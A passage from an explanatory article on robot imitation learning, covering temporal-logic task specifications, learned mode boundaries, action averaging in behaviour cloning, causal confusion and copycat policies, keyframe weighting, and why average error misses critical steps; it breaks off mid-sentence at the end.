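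A subgoal specifies only where a piece of motion should end, but the whole path must also stay within the mode's boundary. For example, the transporting policy can be guaranteed to reach the bowl and still tilt the spoon far enough to spill on the way.

### The requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\to$):

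- $\mathbf{X}p$: $p$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathbf{F}p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$: $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

The scooping requirement says where the task starts, where it has to end, and which mode may follow which:

$$\begin{aligned}a\;\wedge\;\mathbf{GF}d\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big[&(a\to \mathbf{X}a\vee\mathbf{X}b)\wedge(b\to\mathbf{X}a\vee\mathbf{X}b\vee\mathbf{X}c)\\&\wedge(c\to\mathbf{X}a\vee\mathbf{X}b\vee\mathbf{X}c\vee\mathbf{X}d)\wedge(d\to\mathbf{X}d)\big]\end{aligned}$$

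From reaching ($a$), the spoon may keep reaching or start scooping ($b$), but it may not jump to transporting or to done ($d$). If soup spills during transporting, the spoon may fall back to $a$ or $b$ and has to start again. The clause $\mathbf{GF}d$ rules out an attempt that never finishes. The complete formula also maps sensor readings to modes, and it guarantees the right behaviour only if that mapping is correct.

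The final state alone doesn't show whether the motion followed the required order, as with the robot that may have recharged while wet. On the real arm, sensor $t$ responded only to the spoon's distance from the second bowl, so a spoon that arrives empty produces the same final reading as one that has just delivered its soup. Only the empty spoon violates the formula, because it went from $a$ to $d$, which the formula forbids.

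### Invariance and reachability

For the whole plan to work, the policy for each mode must keep the system inside that mode until the next one begins, which is called invariance, and must reach the next mode, which is called reachability. For a mode $\sigma_i$ followed by $\sigma_j$, the formula $\sigma_i\,\mathbf{U}\,\sigma_j$ expresses both.

An arm that spills soup on the way to the bowl violates invariance. Reachability fails if the arm stops partway and never gets to the bowl. Some learned policies do this because they contain a spurious attractor, a point other than the goal where the motion settles.

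Wang and colleagues measured both failures on randomly generated modes. For each mode, they drew one to three demonstrations and trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning network and a dynamical system. They started rollouts from demonstrated states plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5% (small) or 30% (large) of the workspace. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Learned boundary" is a correction that keeps the motion inside the mode.

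| Policy | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network | 88.9 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Cloned network, learned boundary | 91.9 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Dynamical system | 100 | 97.0 | 86.9 |
| Dynamical system, learned boundary | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The dynamical system never failed on the demonstrated states, with or without a boundary, so a test limited to those states would have missed its weakness. The boundary alone was not enough to fix the cloned network, because it stopped the motion from leaving the mode but some paths then got stuck at the boundary.

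### Replanning and learned boundaries

In the first of the method's two parts, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted steps. The robot uses it to choose the next mode from the current sensor reading. If the spoon loses contact with the soup before it has filled, the reading changes from $b$ to $a$. The automaton's new plan is then $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, so the robot goes back for more soup.

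Replanning alone is not enough. If the transporting policy always tilts the spoon too far at the same place, the robot will scoop, spill and return forever. Wang and colleagues saw this looping in simulation when they ran the automaton without boundaries.

The robot doesn't know where the edge of a mode lies, but its sensors register when it has crossed one. After each unplanned exit, the method goes through four steps:

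1. It takes the last state inside the mode and the first state outside.
2. It places a flat cut through the last inside state, with the outside state on one side and the goal and the point of entry on the other.
3. Among the cuts that satisfy this, it chooses the one that passes closest to the goal.
4. From then on, it reduces any velocity that points towards the cut and leaves the velocity along the cut alone.

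The method multiplies the outward part of the velocity by $1-\Gamma(x)$, where the function $\Gamma(x)$ rises from 0 near the goal to 1 at the cut. A tenth of the outward velocity therefore remains at $\Gamma=0.9$, and none remains at the cut. In the experiment with single modes, four cuts were enough to bring the dynamical system to 100%.

### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a dynamical system corrected in this way never crosses a cut and still reaches its goal. From this they derive that the whole motion meets the formula, whatever the size of the disturbances. The proof requires that

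- someone supplies the correct formula, and sensors detect every change of mode without error;
- every mode is convex, meaning that a straight line between two states in the mode stays in the mode, so that flat cuts can enclose it;
- the number of disturbances is finite;
- disturbances lead only to modes that appear in the demonstrations.

The first condition is hard to meet. In the robot experiment, a person sometimes served as the sensor, watching for soup on the spoon and entering the answer. Wang and colleagues have since trained classifiers that recognise modes without step-by-step labels. They slightly disturb a few demonstrations and train a network to distinguish the attempts that still succeed from those that fail.

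The proof also concerns eventual success. The robot finds an edge by crossing it, so the method suits tasks in which the robot can recover from a mistake. If it spills soup, it can return to the bowl for more. But it would break a rule such as "never touch lava" in the course of learning where the lava was.

### Tests on a real arm

For the soup task, a person guided the robot arm through two demonstrations, using red beads as the soup. Six people who did not know how the system worked then disturbed the robot in five trials each, with some working against it and others helping it. In all 30 trials, the robot eventually got at least one bead into the second bowl, which counted as success. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the trials did not compare the system with any other method.

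In an inspection task, the arm has to slide an object along a track in view of a camera and then drop it at a release station. With the dynamical system alone, the arm still went to the release station after a large push, but it skipped the track. With the automaton and learned boundaries, it returned to the entry of the track and tried again until it completed the inspection.

The separate policies can also work for new tasks. Two demonstrations showed chicken and broccoli being added to a pot in different orders. In simulation, editing the formula was then enough to change the order or leave out the broccoli.

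### Is this ordinary distribution shift?

All these failures happened in places the demonstrations had not covered. A critic could therefore call the problem distribution shift, a mismatch between training and execution states, and recommend collecting more data. DAgger, for instance, does this by having the expert label the states the policy reaches.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that DAgger could reduce failures of invariance and describe it as a way of enforcing mode boundaries without naming them. They favor logic partly because it saves effort. They never used more than three demonstrations, and they argue that for a well-defined job, such as factory assembly, writing a formula takes less work than recording hundreds of motions. They also point out that many departures from the demonstrations do no harm. A motion can stray far from the demonstrations and still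 succeed if it stays within a mode, but it can fail after a slight deviation that crosses a mode boundary, so distance from the data doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones.

More demonstrations would also not help a policy that observes only the spoon's pose. If the expert shows what to do after a spill, the recordings will contain the same level spoon moving on to the second bowl when it is full and turning back when it is empty. A policy without a soup sensor cannot distinguish these cases, and squared-error training would give it a motion between the two.

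### Averaging left and right

Such a compromise can be wrong even when every demonstration is correct and the policy sees everything. Suppose a post stands straight ahead. Half the demonstrations steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. For a policy that outputs $u$, the mean squared error is

$$\tfrac12(u+1)^2+\tfrac12(u-1)^2=u^2+1$$

This is smallest at $u=0$, where the policy has an error of 1 but always drives straight into the post. A policy that always steers left gets past every time, even though its error is 2. Absolute error doesn't favor steering left either, because it is the same for every output from −1 to 1.

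*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this case with a real robot that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. Behaviour cloning with squared error pushed the block straight at the obstacle and failed in all 20 trials. The paper's method learns how far each state is from the goal and chooses an action that should bring the robot closer, so it never averages actions. It succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 90% for a reinforcement learning method that learned from the same recordings with rewards added.

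The effect is milder when the middle course doesn't cause a failure. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared steering policies on a real car at three places where a side road branched off, with three passes for each policy. The regression policy had a swerve rate of 89%, compared with 33% for a network that can represent several steering angles at once. But that network needed no fewer interventions over the whole drive, because few stretches of the route offered a choice.

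### What generative policies fix

A generative policy draws an action from a learned distribution. If the distribution has one peak at left and another at right, the policy draws one or the other and almost never the middle. Statisticians also call these peaks modes, but they are unrelated to sensor readings, so "routes" is clearer here. *Behavior Transformers* (2022), an early method of this kind, compared policies that can represent several routes with policies that cannot, using demonstrations that forked around two blocks. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise, are now a common choice.

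Diffusion policies avoid averaging the demonstrated routes, but they don't always keep both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, and every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. Even so, each policy turned the block mostly in one direction, on average in 97.6% of rollouts, and that direction varied between policies. This does no harm while the usual route is open, but if an obstacle blocks it, the policy may fail even though the demonstrations contained a way round.

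Their explanation is that training pairs actions with noise at random, so the noise carries no information about which route to take. When they instead matched each action sequence with a similar noise sample, the rarer route became 6 to 14.6 times as frequent across three simulated tasks.

Separating routes may not explain much of the success of generative policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared generative policies with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. Pan and colleagues also replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples are split between routes. Success on the T-shaped block task fell only from 97% to 95%. They attribute the generative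 policies' advantage on precise tasks to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added in training.

These results are compatible with the failed block-pushing trials. Averaging causes failure when demonstrations diverge at the same observation and the path between them is blocked, but standard benchmarks seldom include both conditions. In driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could produce both left and right turns yet still behave inconsistently when navigating a city without a given route.

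### Adding rules to generative policies

Choosing one demonstrated route also doesn't ensure that the route obeys a rule. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, trained a diffusion policy on varied human demonstrations of moving a can into a box. The policy succeeded in all 50 rollouts, but in 84% of rollouts it broke a rule it had never received: $\mathbf{G}(\text{tilt}<5^\circ)$, or "keep the can within five degrees of upright".

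Their remedy uses a separate model to predict the result of each proposed movement, then adjusts the movement to improve a graded score for how well the rule is met. Violations fell to 4%, and the robot still completed every rollout. Drawing several movements and picking the one with the best score, without adjusting it, left violations at 82%.

Another option is to train the policy on the rules. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated drone two inputs: a plain-language instruction to visit certain places in order, and a formula with further conditions on its position over time. The table gives results, in per cent, for formulas used in training.

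| Training | Meets the formula | Completes the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation demonstrations, no formula | 41.3 | 90.5 |
| Plus imitation of flights that meet the formula | 61.7 | 87.2 |
| Plus imitation and a strong reward for the graded score | 78.8 | 45.0 |
| Plus imitation and comparison with flights that break the formula | 82.0 | 89.0 |

The drone in the first row wasn't given the formula, so 41.3% is the rate at which its usual flights happened to comply. Imitating compliant flights closed only half of the gap between that rate and the best result. The other half came from comparing pairs of similar flights, one that met the formula and one that broke it, and a set of correct demonstrations doesn't contain such pairs. Compliance also rose on formulas with structures absent from training, from 56.8% to 82.0%.

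Neither approach uses an automaton to keep track of progress. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, by Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), adds one to a diffusion policy. The policy proposes several short movements, and a second network predicts which sensor reading each will eventually lead to. The controller scores a movement $A$ by

$$U(A)=\sum_{q'}P(q'\mid A)\,\gamma^{\,d(q')}$$

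where $q'$ is a possible next state of the automaton, $d(q')$ is the number of steps from there to completion, and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. States from which the task can no longer succeed count as zero.

In the soup task with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose that an empty spoon can make one of two movements. The first leads to the soup with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. Otherwise, both lead to the second bowl. Touching the soup leaves two steps to go, so the first movement scores $0.8\times0.9^2$, about 0.65, and the second scores $0.1\times0.9^2$, about 0.08. The controller therefore chooses the first movement.

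The system was trained on six hours of unscripted human control of a simulated arm in a scene with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch. It then met six composite instructions in 94.3% of rollouts on average. Two rival methods that plan states and actions together as one sequence did badly even on single goals. Their planned states always met the goal, such as having the light off or the drawer closed, but their planned actions often failed to produce those states.

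The controller looks only one sensor change ahead, so it lacks the kind of guarantee that Wang, Figueroa and colleagues proved. But it works with camera images and doesn't need convex modes or a policy that provably reaches its goal. It still needs a fixed list of conditions and a reliable way to detect them.

Other systems combine the parts differently. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, used a policy learned from pilots' recorded flights to propose manoeuvres for landing at an airfield without a control tower. A search program then favoured sequences that came closer to meeting

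$$\mathbf{F}\big(\Phi_1\wedge\mathbf{F}(\Phi_2\wedge\mathbf{FG}\,\Phi_3)\big)$$

which says that the aircraft has to visit the three legs of the landing pattern in order and stay on the last. The search improved performance by 60% over imitation without the formula. *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) uses a formula both to order learned arm movements and to adjust their shape. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) drops the verbal instruction altogether and gives the policy a graph of the formula as its only description of the task. In all three, as in the soup task, someone has to state the requirement first, because the policy doesn't work it out from the demonstrations.

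## Do demonstrations show which of their features the task required?

Many rules can fit the same successful demonstrations, so a learner that isn't told the rule can't be sure which one applies. Suppose an expert always carries a full cup level, slowly, and with the left arm. Keeping the cup level is probably essential and using the left arm probably isn't, but all three features appear in every demonstration.

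### Five demonstrations in the same order

Five demonstrations of an assembly task might all place part A before part B because the task requires that order, or because the expert happened to start with A each time even though either order works.

If A must come first, every successful demonstration starts with A. If either order works and the expert picks each equally often, the probability of five A-first demonstrations in a row is $(1/2)^5$, or 1/32. The evidence then favours "A must come first" by 32 to 1.

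But if the expert places A first out of habit, all five demonstrations start with A whether or not the task requires it. The odds are 1 to 1, and they would still be 1 to 1 after 500 demonstrations. In general, if $q$ is the probability that an expert with a free choice starts with A, then

$$\frac{P(\text{five A-first demonstrations}\mid\text{A must come first})}{P(\text{five A-first demonstrations}\mid\text{either order works})}=\frac{1}{q^5}$$

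At $q=0.9$ the ratio is only about 1.7. The recordings don't reveal $q$, because they show only what the expert did.

The number of people who gave the demonstrations also matters. Suppose everyone has a fixed habit, and half of all people would start with A even if the task didn't require it. Five demonstrations that start with A then favour the requirement by only 2 to 1 if they all come from one person, but by 32 to 1 if they come from five people who didn't learn the habit from each other.

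Behaviour cloning learns to place A first whether the task requires that order or the demonstrator just does it out of habit. That works until A is missing. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) describes factory robots that stand idle waiting for one part when they could start on another. Mistaking a habit for a requirement wastes time in this way, but the opposite mistake makes the robot fail the task.

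### Inferring the requirement

Several methods try to recover the requirement itself, so that a planner can meet it in new circumstances. They all need an assumption to make up for the unknown $q$.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, calculate how probable each candidate formula is given the demonstrations. The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, the language used for the soup task. They combine three kinds of clause: a condition always holds, a subtask is eventually complete, or one subtask precedes another. "A before B" becomes $\neg p_B\,\mathbf{U}\,p_A$, meaning that B stays unplaced until A is in place. The method needs a list of possible conditions and subtasks in advance, along with a program that detects them, and it assumes that every demonstration is acceptable.

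Shah and colleagues try two rules for the likelihood of a demonstration. The first treats every clause as equally likely to be true or false by chance, so each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the odds in favor of the formula containing it. Five demonstrations then favor "A before B" by 32 to 1, the same odds as when the expert chooses freely. The second rule assigns the same likelihood to every formula that the demonstration satisfies, so only the prior probabilities can separate those formulas, as when the expert has a habit.

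The doubling rule can also exaggerate the evidence. A fixed order of four subtasks contains six pairs, so under the rule a single demonstration multiplies the odds that the order is required by $2^6=64$. But an expert choosing an order at random would produce that one with probability 1/24, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 24.

In a simulated navigation task and a real table-setting task, the inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones, measured by shared clauses. Some contained extra ordering constraints. Shah and colleagues point out that the extra constraints never cause incorrect behaviour, which is true as long as the robot can still follow them.

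Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, instead assume that the demonstrator approximately minimises a cost, such as distance travelled, while obeying the formula. Suppose the robot has to visit A, 3 metres to its left, and B, 1 metre to its right. Starting with B takes 5 metres and starting with A takes 7. An efficient expert who goes to A first must have a reason, so even one demonstration suggests that the task requires that order. If A were nearer, an efficient expert would start there anyway, and repeating the demonstration would not show whether the order was required.

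The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful because it can be unsafe to ask people to spill drinks or hit obstacles on purpose. To find the region where a condition holds, it needs the expert's movements to be efficient, but the high-level choices only have to be valid. To find the order of steps or other logical structure, it needs those choices to be close to optimal too. It returns the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, whereas Shah and colleagues' doubling rule favours formulas with more clauses.

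Baert and colleagues learn an automaton without needing a list of subtasks. They assume that subgoals are states visited often in the demonstrations, and find them by clustering. Each state of the automaton records which subgoals are complete, and each transition has a probability based on how often the experts took it. This separates what is allowed from what the experts prefer. If experts place a red and a yellow block in either order to build a tower's base, the automaton keeps both orders and gives the more common one a higher probability.

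The automaton can combine parts of different demonstrations. From the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, it also derives A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, because both demonstrations have completed A and B after two steps. This assumes that the order of the first two steps does not affect the last two. But if all five demonstrations start with A, the automaton has no path that starts with B.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that infers an expert's intent from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, proposes short programs that might describe the intent, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then scores how reasonable the demonstration would be if each program were correct, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs. A demonstration with a spatula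 followed by a smaller brush fits both "size order" and "spatula first", so the system needs a prior over what people usually want, which the model supplies. It also assumes that the expert plans roughly rationally. The system raised success rates by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with methods that use a vision-language model for planning but don't test its explanations this way.

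### Learning from the wrong cue

Demonstrations are just as ambiguous about why the expert acted. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so it never starts to brake for a pedestrian. A policy with the dashboard masked has to rely on its view of the road and drives well.

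Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. For example, a driving policy may learn to brake in response to a light that comes on when the expert brakes. Held-out demonstrations don't expose the error because the light and the braking occur together in them too.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. A policy trained on this screen had a lower held-out error than one trained on the ordinary screen, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, where adding the car's past positions to the input reduced held-out error from 0.989 to 0.834. However, the car covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

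### Copycats and stopped cars

A network trained on demonstrations is especially likely to rely on the previous action, because people usually keep doing what they were doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent it, since a network can often infer them from a series of images.

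*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car at a red light. Suppose the car waits for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right on about 299 of the 300 frames and wrong on the one where the light turns green. On the next frame, the expert's last action was to accelerate, so the policy is right again. But when the policy drives the car, it repeats its own last action, so it stays stopped after the light turns green.

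Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy receives the car's speed as input, and in the data a stopped car nearly always stays stopped, so the policy learns to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate. More data can make the problem worse, because routine driving accumulates faster than rare events. As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual cues such as traffic lights. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added explicit training on when to stop and go, but a few cars still remained stopped at traffic lights.

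Wen and colleagues also give a rough condition for when training favours the copycat. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames on which the copycat fails, and suppose its squared error is 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Training then prefers the copycat to the policy that drives best if

$$\epsilon_{CP}<\mathrm{MSE}(\text{best-driving policy})$$

In the red-light example, the copycat policy's error, $\epsilon_{CP}$, is 1/300, or about 0.003. A policy that responds to the light but is off by 0.1 on every frame has a mean squared error of 0.01. Minimizing this error therefore selects the copycat, even though the other policy would drive away on green.

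### Giving more weight to keyframes

Their remedy is to increase the weight of the frames where copying fails:

1. Train a small network to predict each expert action from the expert's previous actions alone.
2. Measure its error on every frame.
3. Train the driving policy with more weight on the frames where that error is large.

If the frame where the light changes is given ten times the weight, the copycat's weighted error rises to about 0.03, while the attentive policy's stays at 0.01. Training now favours the policy that responds to the light.

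Wen and colleagues tested this in dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives the percentage of drives completed. The policies in the right-hand column didn't receive the car's speed and had to work it out from the images.

| Training and input | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Recent images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Recent images, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
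| Recent images, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the speed was given, keyframe weighting offset the harm from the extra images but barely beat the policy that saw only the latest image. Its advantage was much clearer when the policy needed the earlier images to estimate speed.

When given the car's speed, the weighted policy completed more drives than the unweighted one but had a slightly higher held-out error on the same images. It was more accurate at the changes and slightly less accurate on the far more numerous ordinary frames. Without the speed, it was more accurate on both. Too much weight on keyframes also causes failures, and some policies trained that way couldn't stay in their lane. Wen and colleagues warn that the method could also amplify recording errors, since a mislabelled action looks like a sudden change.

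### Newer policies and longer histories

Newer policies can fail by making too little use of the history they are given, rather than by copying past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the previous action predicts the next one, both in demonstrations and in rollouts. For regression policies, which output one best estimate, the link was stronger in rollouts than in demonstrations, as the copycat problem would suggest. For diffusion policies, it was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker.

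Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones, and success rates on tasks with long histories roughly tripled on average. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this extra objective didn't always make long histories useful. Freezing an image encoder trained on short histories also contributed to the gains.

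Another option is to select only the relevant past images. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to do this, for instance so that a robot searching a room remembers where it has looked. Success rates on four real tasks were 70% higher than with the best alternative. The researchers attribute many failures of policies with full histories to accidental correlations in the training data.

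False cues can also come from the scene. *CofactVLA* (2026) addresses robot policies that follow a familiar layout or a prominent object instead of the instruction. It compares what the policy does with and without the instruction, which helps isolate the instruction's effect.

### Varied demonstrations and interventions

Varied demonstrations help more than a larger number of similar ones. After five demonstrations that start with A, one successful demonstration that starts with B shows that A need not come first, while five more that start with A may add nothing. Similarly, a learner would find out more about a false cue, such as the brake light, from a few recordings in which the light is broken than from many hours of ordinary driving.

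In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) deliberately vary the starting state to find features that don't influence the expert, then hide those features from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert relies on. They test the method on two simple simulated control tasks.

An intervention can also create a situation that the expert's habits would never produce. For example, an experimenter can place B first and let the expert continue. If the expert simply adds A, either order is probably fine, but if the expert removes B, A probably has to come first.

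De Haan and colleagues find the true cues by intervention: they train one network that can work with any subset of the input features, run it with different subsets, and keep the features that lead to high reward. In two simple control tasks, this method came close to the performance of policies without the false cue after tens of attempts. But the method needs a score for each attempt and features that are already separate, and Wen and colleagues couldn't apply it to their driving images. Querying the expert also worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

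Human takeovers are a practical form of intervention. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep a trained robot policy fixed and train a small module to add corrections to its actions. The module learns from moments when an operator takes over. Two hours of takeovers raised the success rate for plugging into sockets from 10.0% to 53.3%, over 30 trials. Retraining the whole policy with two hours of corrections resulted in a 20.0% success rate.

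The module learns the difference between the operator's action and the original policy's. If it also receives the original action as input, it can cancel that action exactly and must then learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. In a simulated placement task, adding this input cut success from 95% to 40%, below the 57.5% that the original policy achieved alone. Guo and colleagues note that some researchers attribute such failures to distribution shift rather than causal confusion, but consider the problem unsolved either way.

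### Failed demonstrations

A failed attempt can show that a feature matters, but only if the learner knows that it failed. Plain behaviour cloning treats every recording as something to copy. In *CARF*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) first trained policies on successful demonstrations alone. When they added all the failed ones, success rates fell on all five tasks.

Their own method divides each failed recording into segments. A scoring network, trained on successful demonstrations and on copies of them with random gripper errors, estimates how much each segment advances the task. The policy learns to imitate the useful segments and avoid those that ruin the attempt. Training omits the unclear ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

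| Task | Successes only | All recordings copied | Failures used selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 38 | 32 | 48 |
| Put groceries in a cupboard (simulated) | 23 | 20 | 28 |
| Put an item in a drawer (simulated) | 62 | 53 | 69 |
| Hang a mug (real) | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Cooking sequence (real) | 55 | 45 | 70 |

In 20 rollouts per policy on the real tasks, successes in mug hanging rose from 10 to 17. Imitating the useful segments alone gave 70% success, and avoiding the bad ones alone gave 60%, so both parts contributed. But the method assumes that a change in the gripper marks the end of a subtask, so it doesn't discover from scratch what counts as progress. This assumption suits grasping better than tasks such as wiping, where contact is continuous.

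*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) found that adding failed demonstrations without labels made almost no difference. On a simulated cube-lifting task, 50 successful demonstrations gave a success rate of 71.0%, and adding 50 failures gave 71.6%. The researchers then gave the policy an extra set of learned values for each demonstration and trained it to separate successes from failures. This raised the success rate to 77.8%, but the extra values gave 74.2% without any failures, so the failures account for only about half of the gain.

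The choice of failures mattered more than their number. Ten failures that the trained network treated much like successes raised the rate to 79.4%, while the ten it treated most differently left it at 71.8%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the small lead of the ten similar failures over all 50 is uncertain. The gap between similar and dissimilar failures is larger, and it makes sense because a failed attempt that differs from a successful one in only a few respects has fewer possible explanations.

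## Why does average error miss the steps that decide the outcome?

An average over steps gives each step the same weight, but in many tasks only a few steps need precision. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and 10 of them are critical, meaning that a wrong action there sharply lowers the chance of completing the task. The other 190 are free steps, such as carrying an object through open space, where an error does little harm. Two policies have these squared errors:

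| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 190 free steps | 1 | 2 |
| Each of the 10 critical steps | 4 | 0.5 |
| Average over all 200 steps | 1.15 | 1.93 |

Policy A has the lower average, but its error is eight times as large where it matters. The critical steps make up 5% of the task, so

$$\text{average error}=0.95\,e_{\text{free}}+0.05\,e_{\text{critical}}$$

A's critical error could rise from 4 to 19.5, 39 times B's, before A's average error exceeded B's. The median would be even less sensitive, staying at 1 for A and 2 for B however badly either policy does at the critical steps.

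B would come out ahead if each critical step had six times the weight of a free one. Keyframe weighting makes this kind of correction during training. Averaging also dilutes the important errors in a written answer if a few tokens decide whether it is correct.

### When every critical step has to succeed

If a task requires all $K$ critical steps to succeed, its success rate is

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k$$

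where $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. If errors are independent and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the policy completes 77% of tasks with five critical steps, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. To complete 90% of the tasks with twenty critical steps, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Correlated errors can change these figures a great deal. Suppose glare blinds the camera in one attempt in twenty, every critical step in that attempt fails, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task, even with twenty steps. If instead exactly one of the twenty steps fails in every attempt, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, each step is still 95% reliable but the task never succeeds. So if we know only that each step is 95% reliable, the task's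 success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95% for twenty steps, and from 75% to 95% for five.

The product is also too pessimistic if the policy can recover. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), a study of robot planning, gives the example of a robot that has to insert two strawberries. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.30, but the robot may try each insertion three times, which raises the probability to $1-(1-0.30)^3$, or about 0.66, if attempts are independent. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.34 with two strawberries and 0.06 with six, so retries help but don't remove the effect of having many critical steps.

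Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a simple model of an agent to illustrate the value of recovery. At each step, an error-free run develops an error with probability 0.03, and a run with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error recovers with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% survive.

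Real agents seem to benefit from recovering from their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), language-model agents completed 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, but only 20.6% of runs in which they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors brought no improvement, as agents completed 18.0% of those runs. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, because easier tasks make it easier both to recover from errors and to finish.

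A step's reliability can also depend on the length of the task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two language models the same problems at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps in all four experiments. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. So multiplying per-step reliabilities measured on short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

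### Which states are critical?

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, define critical states by how much the choice of action matters. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. In a pass-or-fail task, this is roughly the best chance of success that remains after the action. A state is non-critical if it has a large set $\mathcal{G}(s)$ of good actions, where

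$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{H}\qquad\text{for every }a\in\mathcal{G}(s)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $H$ is the effective length of the task. A policy that loses $\varepsilon/H$ at each of $H$ steps finishes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result. Actions outside $\mathcal{G}(s)$ lose a larger amount, $\Delta(s)$. A state is critical if it has no such large set of good actions.

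For example, a robot can get through a wide tunnel by heading in many directions, but only a few directions work at a narrow doorway. An arm far from an object can approach it in many ways, but has to close its gripper carefully. On a path along a cliff edge, every state is critical, so the average includes no steps where errors are harmless. But each step still adds another factor to the product that gives the probability of success.

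Kumar and colleagues use this definition to compare behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. In their proof, the two methods do equally well at critical states, and reinforcement learning gains its advantage at the non-critical states. Cloning copies the recorded mixture of actions, including occasional bad ones, and the bound on its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. Reinforcement learning can use the rewards to settle on any good action, and its probability of choosing a bad one falls exponentially with the amount of data for that state.

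The result requires that

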